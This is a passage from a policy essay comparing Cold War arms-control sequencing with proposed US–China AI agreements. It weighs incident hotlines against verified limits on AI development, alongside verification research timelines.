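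| 30 August 1963 | Hotline begins operating |
| November 1969 | SALT talks open |
| 30 September 1971 | Accidents Measures Agreement signed |
| 25 May 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement signed |
| 26 May 1972 | ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement signed |

Using the hotline cannot have built the habits that produced the test ban, because the two governments signed the ban before the hotline carried its first official message. They had also been negotiating over tests for almost five years. The missile crisis better explains both agreements. It frightened the two leaders, and each then wanted agreements he had been unable or unwilling to conclude before. McGuire makes the same connection and adds that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

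The hotline did not soon lead to limits on missiles either. Washington and Moscow were about to announce talks in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not begin until 15 months later. Relations between the governments clearly affected the timing, as Gray would expect, but the two sides could reach agreements without good relations. Two weeks before the Moscow summit of May 1972, Nixon ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Soviet leaders received him anyway, because both sides wanted the agreements enough to tolerate considerable hostility elsewhere.

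The Accidents Measures Agreement came eight months before the first missile limits, but it grew out of the SALT talks, which were already almost two years old. The talks on limits therefore mostly led to the accidents agreement, rather than the reverse. The launch notices of 1988 likewise came out of the START talks. The risk reduction centres better support the case for small steps. In September 1987, three months before signing the INF Treaty, the two governments agreed to set up the centres, which they then used to send the treaty's notifications. But the talks on the missiles it covered had begun in 1981, so the centres made the limits easier to run and did not bring them about.

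The Chinese record is similar. In the 28 years since Washington and Beijing agreed on a leaders' hotline, they have added several more accords of the same kind but have not agreed to limit either side's weapons. This evidence doesn't prove that small accords never help, because we can't know how the 1972 talks would have gone without the accidents agreement. Finishing one text may have made the SALT delegations more confident of finishing another. But the order of events in the Cold War is not enough reason to expect an AI hotline to lead to a treaty.

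### Can a small success get in the way?

The opposite worry is that easy agreements use up the political attention that harder ones need. Leaders can present a hotline as proof that they have dealt with the danger. In his foreword to Dodge's study, Keith Payne complains that every American administration wants to bring home "a shiny arms control trophy" and then resists admitting that it has failed.

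The best historical support for this worry comes from the partial test ban, which was itself a limit. It moved American and Soviet tests underground, where they no longer spread much fallout, and public pressure for a full ban weakened. The two countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force. The partial ban may have delayed the full one. But the negotiators of 1963 could not agree on inspections, so without the partial treaty the two countries might have kept testing in the atmosphere.

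The evidence is even weaker for risk-reduction accords. The accidents agreement did not delay SALT I, even though people from the same delegations worked on both.

Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress proposed five results for the AI talks: an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing frontier development, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents on the risk of losing control. The governments agreed to a channel for incidents, but neither of their published texts contains the definition, the working group or the commitment to publish. Leaders may have taken the easiest item and stopped, or the other items may never have been acceptable. Trump opposed curbs on AI both before and after the channel was created, so it does not seem to have changed his position.

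### Three strategies and the time they need

Governments could complete risk-reduction accords before turning to limits, work on both at once, or go straight to limits. The right choice depends largely on whether they can develop ways to verify limits before they need those limits.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody can yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but that states could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust. The estimate allows for some setbacks, including rapid progress in training methods and governments that insist on protecting military secrets. They expect rules for AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years.

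The time available is more uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts from 2025 whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. The Center for American Progress reports that one leading developer says this automation has already begun. Automated research could make progress too fast for a treaty to follow, even if it does not produce an uncontrollable system.

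Five years of serious work on verification would end in late 2031 if it began now. If governments first spent two years getting the dialogue and the incident channel to work, it would end in late 2033, after all those median dates.

| Strategy | What must be true about AI progress | What must be true about verification |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction first | Limits will not be needed for about seven years | Governments can leave the work until contacts have matured and still finish in time |
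| Both at once | Limits will not be needed for about five years | Rivals will do joint research before they trust each other |
| Limits first | Limits may be needed within five years | Existing methods are good enough, and governments will accept the intrusion |

Starting with risk reduction alone is therefore a bet that progress will be slow or that limits will never be needed. McGuire is also betting on having enough time, because he would delay an agreement until export controls had widened the American lead. People who think AI will stay controllable, or that governments will manage it well enough at home, can reasonably accept the first bet. It is harder to accept for anyone who thinks limits will probably be necessary but would be premature today.

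Harack and colleagues consider limits on AI unverifiable today, while Scher and colleagues think the agreement in their MIRI plan would work if governments adopted it now. Aaron Scher is an author of both works, and the disagreement is smaller than it looks because they consider different kinds of verification. Harack and colleagues look for methods that protect the owner's secrets, whereas the MIRI plan would put inspectors in data centres with continuous physical access to the chips. Going straight to limits therefore depends on whether the two governments are frightened enough to let a rival's inspectors in.

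Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes would need less preparation. But such programmes are a poor safeguard against a secret attempt to build superintelligence, because a dozen loyal engineers on a military project might all keep quiet.

Waiting also has a drawback that the table omits. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, warns that rules will become harder to apply as commercial networks grow and more developers release models for download. It counts only about two dozen frontier organisations in the two countries, few enough for governments to summon their chief executives by name. The essay considers a notification channel self-enforcing because both countries are vulnerable to accidents, but it favours going further.

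Working on both at once has a better precedent than either of the other strategies, since the superpowers did roughly this between 1969 and 1972. Joint work on verification also has a precedent. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it at the time, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August and September 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Relations were improving quickly by then, so the experiment was not the only cause, but it addressed the doubt about measurement that had helped delay ratification.

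Work on the AI equivalent has begun on a small scale. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that records network traffic on one rack of NVIDIA chips and repeats some of the calculations. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring methods and publishes both failures and successes. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. An American pilot would not by itself reassure the Chinese government, which would want its own engineers to take the equipment apart.

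The strongest reason to start this research early is that demand for limits may come suddenly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and to avoid it the two governments agree to let China check that American development is going slowly. Negotiators in such a crisis would have to use whatever methods already existed, as they did in 1963. The fright over Cuba had made a test ban possible, but the treaty covered only tests that each side could already detect from outside.

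If limits become necessary in 2028, the full verification system that Harack and colleagues describe would not be ready, even if work on it began now. Governments would have to rely on inspectors, chip counts and informants. A few years of joint trials could still show which of these methods a rival can fool, and help the two sides learn how to run inspections that both would tolerate. Governments could pursue this research and the incident channel at the same time.
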